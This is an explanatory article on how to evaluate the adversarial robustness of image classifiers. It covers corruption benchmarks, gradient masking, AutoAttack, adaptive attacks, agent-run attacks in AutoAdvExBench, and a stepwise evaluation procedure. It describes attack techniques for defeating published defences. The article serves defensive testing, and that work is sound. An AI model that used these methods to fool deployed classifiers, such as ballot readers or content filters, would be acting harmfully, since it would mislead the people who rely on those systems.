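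ℓ∞ training hardly changed grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made it much worse on MNIST, mostly because of shifts. When the MNIST grid contained only shifts, accuracy was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the ℓ∞-trained one. With only rotations, the two networks were almost equal, at 71.0% and 72.0%.

Engstrom and colleagues call robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts "largely orthogonal". When they combined the two kinds of change, the loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each alone. Some networks do well under PGD and fail the rotation test, so a rotation test is not strictly weaker than PGD.

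### Common corruptions

Random tests are well suited to measuring how a classifier handles damage that nobody designed to fool it. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity. The 15 kinds are three of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Networks should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well they cope with unfamiliar damage.

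Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a classifier's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, meaning that its error was on average 76.7% of AlexNet's.

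A network can improve on this score simply by being more accurate on all pictures. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of unaltered pictures and ResNet-50 mislabels 23.9%. Suppose a corruption raises these rates to 80% and 64%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 64/80 = 80%, a better score than AlexNet's, even though its error rate rose by 40.1 points and AlexNet's rose by 36.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this increase separately as the relative mCE, and ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

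Larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2%, and ResNeXt-50 had a relative mCE of 88.6%. These scores are from 2019 and are for networks that were already a few years old, so they don't indicate how current models would perform.

The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. A harbour camera operator should give fog more weight and could ignore elastic stretching. Changing the weights can change which network ranks best, as the results for adversarial training show.

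### Which corruptions adversarial training helps with

Ford and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark on an ordinary network, on the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, and on a network trained with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
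| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised the overall average by 4.6 points, but it helped with only eight of the 15 corruptions and made the network worse on the other seven. Ford and colleagues report that adversarial training did better than noise training on every kind of blur, but the ordinary network was slightly better than the adversarially trained one on motion blur and defocus blur.

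Part of the adversarially trained network's loss on fog and contrast was already present on unaltered pictures. At the mildest severity, it was about 8 points behind on both corruptions, roughly the same gap as on unaltered pictures. At the highest severity it fell much further behind, scoring 55.3% against 85.7% on contrast and 44.2% against 76.6% on fog.

Ford and colleagues don't establish the cause. One plausible explanation is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixel values, and both kinds of training train a network to ignore small differences. Training on stronger noise, up to σ = 0.4, lowered accuracy on low-contrast images further, to 41.5%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

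Accuracy under noise can also help expose a defence that doesn't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that relied on gradient masking, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. They recommend being sceptical of any defence that is said to resist attacks but doesn't improve accuracy on corrupted pictures.

The check can be wrong in both directions. Hendrycks and Dietterich showed networks short sequences in which a picture gradually changes, for example by tilting or getting brighter, and counted how often the label switched. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that researchers had already broken, cut this rate by 41% on small ImageNet pictures. Conversely, the adversarially trained MNIST network withstood PGD well but did worse than an ordinary network under noise.

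### Plain noise against commercial services

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) tested image-recognition services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They took 100 ImageNet pictures of cats and applied Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white values), rotation or colour removal, each at four settings. A change counted as successful if the service's top label was no longer "cat".

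The two kinds of noise fooled Google's, Microsoft's and Clarifai's services almost every time. Amazon's service still labelled more than half of the altered pictures correctly, and Goodman and Wei suspect it cleans up pictures before classifying them. None of these changes required a surrogate, a gradient or any knowledge of machine learning.

The study overstates how fragile the services were, for several reasons:

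- Microsoft's service labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats correctly, so an "attack" that changed nothing would have succeeded 42% of the time.
- The noise was strong. The listed variances of 0.05 to 0.20 correspond to σ between 0.22 and 0.45, although a formula in the paper treats the same numbers as standard deviations.
- The rotations were 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees, all beyond the usual limit of 30.
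- All the altered pictures came from one class, and the services may have changed a good deal since 2019.

Even so, random changes were enough to defeat three of the four services. An attacker who didn't mind visible noise would not have needed to run a search against those three.

### Who chooses the input

The argument against random tests also depends on the attacker searching within the same perturbation set. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for but did not find a compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that people can't notice.

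People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with the altered picture. Spammers design an image from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Designers of such cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind can blow signs over.

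These attackers still choose their inputs, so an average error rate is still not a good measure of security. But the examples show that a small limit on pixel changes can exclude the easiest attacks. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random position and angle across MNIST digits. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD, made a mistake after a median of six queries.

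In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network from Mądry and colleagues mislabels 4.8% of unaltered pictures and the adversarially trained one mislabels 12.7%. The attack therefore takes about 21 attempts on average against the first and 8 against the second, so by this measure adversarial training made the network less secure.

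In the same paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He argued that the volume of the error set usually doesn't matter for security, because an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, work repeatedly and carry over to other models. FGSM produces only one altered picture for each original, which takes up no volume, yet it reliably fools most undefended networks.

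Goodfellow's proposal is to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often attacks are likely. Suppose an ordinary network has clean accuracy a₁ and robust accuracy r₁, and a defended one has a₂ and r₂. If an attacker alters a share s of all inputs, the defended network makes fewer mistakes when

s > (a₁ − a₂) / [(a₁ − a₂) + (r₂ − r₁)]

For the two networks from Mądry and colleagues, with the ordinary one at 0% accuracy under attack, the threshold is 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%. Robust networks have improved since, and the threshold is about 7% when the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is compared with the best ordinary one. If a mistake caused by an attacker is ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls below 1%.

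Most cameras on a factory line would not reach even that threshold, and an average over realistic damage is the right measure for them. A content filter might easily reach the threshold. The share of attacks can also rise quickly once somebody finds one that works and others copy it, so a low rate in the past is weak evidence that a system will stay safe.

### Scores between the average and the worst case

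Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between the two extremes. As Robey and colleagues present it, the score for one picture is

(E[L(x + δ, y)^q])^(1/q)

where δ is a random draw from the perturbation set and q is at least 1. With q = 1, this is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the highest loss remains, apart from losses on a set with zero probability.

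If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, a picture with error rate μ gets a score of μ^(1/q). An error rate of 0.1% gives a score of 0.001 at q = 1, 0.50 at q = 10 and 0.93 at q = 100.

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear meaning and that the score is hard to compute. Suppose q = 100 and the classifier is wrong on 0.1% of draws for a picture. A tester who makes 100 draws will see no errors about 90% of the time and estimate the score as 0. A single error raises the estimate to 0.955.

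Their own measure uses a tolerance ρ. A picture counts as correct if

P[f(x + δ) gives a wrong label] ≤ ρ

For other losses, they replace the maximum over the perturbation set with the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause much of the drop in accuracy from adversarial training, so ignoring them should make a network more useful. On CIFAR-10, their training method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when the networks had to withstand 99% of the perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit.

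The table compares the two scales on the five invented pictures from the start, which have error rates of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 94%. For the scale with q, it gives 100% minus the average score.

| Scale with q | Result | Scale with ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (average case) | 76% | ρ = 20% | 80% |
| q = 10 | 36% | ρ = 5% | 60% |
| q = 100 | 22% | ρ = 1% | 40% |
| Limit of large q | 20% | ρ = 0 | 20% |

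Both scales end at the worst-case accuracy of 20%. But a high tolerance gives a result above the average-case accuracy, because the picture that fails 20% of the time then counts as correct every time.

The tolerance is easier to test than the worst case. About 300 random draws without an error give 95% confidence that a picture's error rate is below 1%. In a grid of 775 rotations and shifts, a rate that low means at most seven settings cause an error, which is a strong result for a camera that tilts at random. But it gives almost no protection against an attacker who searches for harmful pixel changes. The cat picture in the linear example would pass even with a far smaller tolerance, and an attacker can still change its label.

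## Combining the tests in one evaluation

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the search missed a perturbation that would have worked, and the score looks the same in both cases. With gradient masking, for example, perturbations that cause misclassification exist, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. A tester can usually detect this only by running several kinds of test and checking whether the results are consistent.

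### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine were robust to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the claims about them held up.

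Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of masking, each of which needs a different remedy.

Shattered gradients come from a step in the classifier that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros, so the exact gradient is zero. But a change of 8/255 takes 0.68 to 0.71, which changes the seventh digit to a one. The attack uses the real encoding to compute the label and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. With pixel changes limited to about 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% in the defence's original evaluation and 0% under the new attack.

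Random gradients come from defences that change something by chance on every run. One of them resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and added a random border. A gradient from one run fits only that size and border, so the attacker averages over many runs:

∇ₓE[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓL(t(x), y)]

Here t is the random change, and the average runs over all its possible values. The strongest attack the inventors tried had left accuracy at 32.8%, and they had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Attacking with the averaged gradient reduced accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if it worked in all ten runs.

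Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend, a defence that uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it, had this problem. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an attack that approximated the cleaning step reduced this to 9%.

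Masking can also occur in a network without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to classify bubbles on scanned ballots as blank or marked. Standard gradient attacks failed against three ordinary convolutional networks because rounding errors turned the gradients into zeros. Auto-PGD's newer loss avoids this problem, but it uses the third-highest class score, which a two-class classifier doesn't have, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify the loss before the attack worked.

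### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A single gradient step fools more pictures than many small steps do.
- A black-box attack fools more pictures than a white-box attack.
- Some pictures keep their correct label even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 draws or more, finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
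- A larger limit doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

None of these should happen if the white-box search works well. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, and a larger limit on changes to the image still allows every change that a smaller one does. With no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. In the ballot experiment accuracy stayed above zero, which showed that the search was not working well.

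"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" had reported one of these signs. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained network. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 30%. In the same study, the network from Mądry and colleagues, which was adversarially trained without the encoding, kept 47%. Adding the encoding had therefore made adversarial training less effective, probably because the attack used during training was too weak.

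A gap of 13 points suggests that something is wrong with the white-box attack, but a smaller gap is weaker evidence. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 88.56% accuracy under the black-box Square Attack and 90.57% under their best gradient attack. But Mądry and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 89.3% with 20 restarts of PGD, so much of the difference comes from how long the gradient search ran. A gap of two points is therefore a reason to run the white-box attack for longer.

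The absence of warning signs doesn't rule out masking either, and Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case.

Noise scores can also help show whether a defence has moved the decision boundary or only hidden the gradient. Ford and colleagues found that defences that only make gradients vanish don't improve these scores, and the half-space formula explains why. Moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the error rate under noise with σ = 0.25 from 34% to 2.3%, while hiding the gradient leaves it at 34%. This check can be wrong, so a defence with a poor noise score should be tested with more attacks before it is judged.

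### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would no longer have to choose and tune their own attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the newer loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest harmful change, also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
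- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a network labels 1,000 unaltered pictures correctly. The three gradient attacks together fool 400 of them, and Square Attack fools 150, including 30 that the gradient attacks missed. Together, the four attacks fool 430 pictures, so 570, or 57%, count as robust. Reporting only the gradient attacks' result would give 60%.

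Calculating the share of images that survived every attack requires the results for each image. If a paper reports only that 60% survived the gradient attacks and 85% survived Square Attack, the share that survived both could be anywhere from 45% to 60%.

The reported accuracy also depends on the denominator. If the 1,000 pictures are those the network classified correctly from a test set of 1,250, clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 570/1,250, or 45.6%. The 57% figure is also correct, but it excludes pictures that the network got wrong without any attack.

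In symbols, let c(a, x) be 1 if picture x keeps its correct label under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Counting picture by picture gives

meanₓ minₐ c(a, x) ≤ minₐ meanₓ c(a, x)

where the right-hand side is the score under the single strongest attack. The difference can be small, but it is never in the network's favour.

The table shows the accuracy of four networks under each attack. The CIFAR-10 limit is about 8/255 and the MNIST limit is 0.3. The second row is a defence that Wang and Zhang published in 2019. The third is k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero.

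| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, newer loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

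The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on the first network, as a tester would hope, but their results differ on the k-Winners-Take-All network. Small changes to a picture switch different values on and off inside that network, so its output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide. FAB failed on every picture that the network had labelled correctly, while Square Attack, which uses no gradient, did better than any of the white-box attacks.

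Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from published defences. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for every network but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight.

They also compared each attack's score with that of the best single attack on the same network. The largest gaps were 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for Auto-PGD with the newer loss. The last is the most reliable attack to run alone, but it would still have overstated the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All by more than half.

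Defences with a random component need extra care, because they may label the same picture differently on different runs. For these defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and repeated the test five times. One such defence had a reported accuracy of 40.8%, but only 18.2% in their test.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved on each network, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). When this differs from the AutoAttack result, it is the better estimate of worst-case accuracy. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

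### Faulty copies of good attacks

The result also depends on the software that implements the attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks, including different implementations of the same method, on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They gave every attack the same limit on network runs and gradient computations. For each attack, they plotted the network's accuracy against the size of the allowed change and compared this curve with the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each size. An attack that matches the lowest accuracy at every size has an optimality of 100%.

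The AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the ART library's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some libraries also return the last image an attack produced instead of the best one it found. A tester using the weaker version would report higher robustness for the same network without making any visible mistake.

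Testers can check for faulty attack software by first running it on a network with a known score. If a tester's copy of AutoAttack leaves the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues with 55% accuracy instead of 44.04%, the copy is probably faulty.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed suite can fail against a defence that the suite's designers didn't foresee. Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this for 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all 13 below the claimed figures. For most, accuracy fell to that of an undefended network.

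Nearly all of the original papers included adaptive attacks. Such tests had been almost unknown in 2017, and about a third of defence papers included them in 2018. But many researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

Much of the work was choosing what the search should maximise. Suppose a defence rejects suspicious images, and an attack maximises the sum of the classifier's loss and a score for evading the detector. The sum can keep rising because the classifier becomes more wrong, while the detector still rejects every image. Even a perfect search would then fail. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of fault in several evaluations.

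Attacks on detectors often had a different goal. The attacker takes an unaltered picture of another class, such as a dog, and changes the cat picture until the values in one of the network's inner layers match those for the dog. A detector that relies on those values is then unlikely to reject the cat picture, and the classifier labels it "dog".

In other cases they attacked only the one or two components of a complicated defence that mattered, or replaced the gradient search with a black-box attack. No single strategy worked on all 13 defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

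That conclusion has since become less certain. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work. An agent, a language model that can write and run code, receives a defence's source code and 1,000 pictures. It must return altered versions of the pictures, with the changes kept within a set limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The benchmark contains 51 defences from research code and 24 that experts rewrote as teaching exercises. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

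The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in Carlini and colleagues' summary, broke 79% and 30%. These models were available in mid-2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

A defence in this benchmark can remain unbroken for reasons other than robustness. In a preprint from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues report how far an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with the 51 research defences. It got 31 to run in a usable form, computed gradients through 22, succeeded with a single gradient step on 13, and broke 11 with a full attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, so many failures were due more to old code than to robustness. When agents reached the last stage and failed, the usual cause was gradient masking, which they never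 managed to fix.

Agents are cheap enough to add to an evaluation. In the preprint, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. A successful attempt refutes the claimed accuracy, but a failed one is weak evidence that the defence is robust, so agents don't yet replace an expert who has studied the defence.

### The state of evaluation in 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small pixel changes "largely unsolved" and say that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They mostly discuss language models, which they consider harder to test. For an image classifier, in their view, the tester only has to make sure that the gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples.

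*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of recent papers, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings, such as certain batch sizes and learning rates. A defence that passed a careful test in one paper may therefore need to be tested again when somebody retrains it with different settings.

The same review discusses diffusion purification, in which an image generator adds noise to a picture and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. It reports that earlier tests overstated the robustness of this method because they computed the gradient through the random steps incorrectly and judged each picture on a single run. PixelDefend also used a generator to clean up pictures, and its first evaluation failed for a similar reason.

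*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness scores are very sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. To compare two published scores, a reader needs to know the settings and implementation used for each.

### A full procedure

The tests can be put in an order in which the cheaper ones come first and each result helps to check the next:

1. State the claim. It should name the perturbation set, what the attacker can see, and the accuracy, for example "60% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 against an attacker with the weights". Athalye and colleagues say that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries. They also reject small limits on computing time, because a defence that makes an attack ten times slower hasn't become more robust.
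2. Measure clean accuracy and accuracy under noise and common corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C. Low scores refute the claim that the classifier copes with ordinary pictures or accidental damage. A noise score that a defence leaves unchanged is also a sign of masking.
3. Search rotations, shifts, covered regions and shadows. A good result on a full grid of rotations and shifts is strong evidence. A bad one refutes any general claim of robustness to changes that people barely notice, whatever the classifier's score on pixel changes.
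4. Run white-box attacks with several losses and restarts, then increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Repeat the attack at larger limits to check that accuracy drops to zero. The result refutes any claimed accuracy above the share of pictures that survive.
5. Run black-box attacks, both by query and by transfer from a similar network. They can refute the white-box score if they fool pictures that the gradient attacks missed. They also estimate the risk from an attacker who lacks the weights.
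6. Design an attack for this particular defence, ideally with someone who had no part in building it. It can refute the score from the standard suite. If the defence changes afterwards, this step has to start again.
7. Compute a guarantee where a method exists. Only this step can show that no future attack will push accuracy below a certain value.

The final step can show how much further any attack could lower the score. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% at a limit of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no attack within that limit can lower it by more than another 0.64 points. Most networks have no such proof, and for them the best available estimate of worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures classified correctly in every test from steps 4 to 6.

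The number of test pictures limits the precision of all these scores. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 pictures per network. At that sample size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. A one-point difference between two defences therefore means little, unless the tester uses the same pictures for both and compares the results picture by picture.

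Other researchers should be able to repeat the tests, because an accuracy claim is hard to check if the classifier no longer runs. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code from only 46. Most of the problems came from outdated software and missing instructions, and they don't claim that the other papers are wrong.

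### Why an average misleads

The hypothetical results below are for a CIFAR-10 network with and without a new defence. The defence's developers have run only the gradient attacks and claim 68% robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Test | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 95% | 92% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 60% | 61% |
| Grid of rotations and shifts | 3% | 4% |
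| Gradient attacks | 0% | 68% |
| Square Attack | 2% | 51% |
| All four attacks, picture by picture | 0% | 47% |
| Adaptive attack | – | 6% |

The noise score has barely changed, which is the first reason to doubt the defence. Square Attack then fools the classifier on more images than the gradient attacks do, although it has less information. Both results suggest gradient masking, and the adaptive attack confirms it by showing that robust accuracy is at most 6%. The defence also barely improves accuracy on rotated images.

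The seven scores with the defence average 47%, but this doesn't describe the accuracy that any real user of the classifier would see. An attacker with the weights would use the adaptive attack and reduce accuracy to 6%, while somebody with ordinary pictures would see 92%.

Averaging the results of several attacks has another fault, which is that adding a weaker test raises the score. If two attacks leave accuracy at 60% and 85%, the average is 72.5%. Adding an attack that never succeeds raises it to 81.7%, although the network is unchanged. Under picture-by-picture counting, an extra attack can only lower the score or leave it the same.

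Picture-by-picture counting can also cover different perturbation sets. If an attacker can either rotate a picture or change its pixels, the picture should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly in both tests. This still overstates robustness to an attacker who can do both at once, because Engstrom and colleagues found that the accuracy losses from the two kinds of change roughly add up. Measuring robustness to that attacker requires a separate test that applies both changes to each picture.

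Some averages make sense because their weights reflect how often something happens. For example, a corruption score can weight each kind of damage by how common it is, and Goodfellow weights clean and robust accuracy by the expected share of attacked pictures. Nobody can justify such weights for a list of attacks, since an attacker would use the best one.

The acceptable score also depends on the application. Mahmood and colleagues point out that researchers usually want an attack to succeed at least half the time, but that a 5% success rate can be enough to change the result of some elections. A ballot reader with 95% robust accuracy could therefore be unfit for use, even if it ranked first on a leaderboard.

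### What standards and law ask for

Official documents contain less detail on procedure than the research literature. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, defines terms and describes known defences and their limits. It is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of three kinds of assessment methods: statistical, such as measuring accuracy under random noise; formal, such as producing a certificate; and empirical, such as running a trial under realistic conditions. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a certain property over a stated range of inputs.

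Cinà and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets strict robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists inputs designed to make a model fail among the threats that providers must address where appropriate, but it doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation limit or a minimum score.

A requirement this general leaves the choice of test to the provider, the assessor or a later technical standard. Cinà and colleagues warn that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool. An assessor who receives a single robustness score should therefore ask for the perturbation set, the attacker's access to the model, the exact software and settings, and the result of an attack designed for that system.
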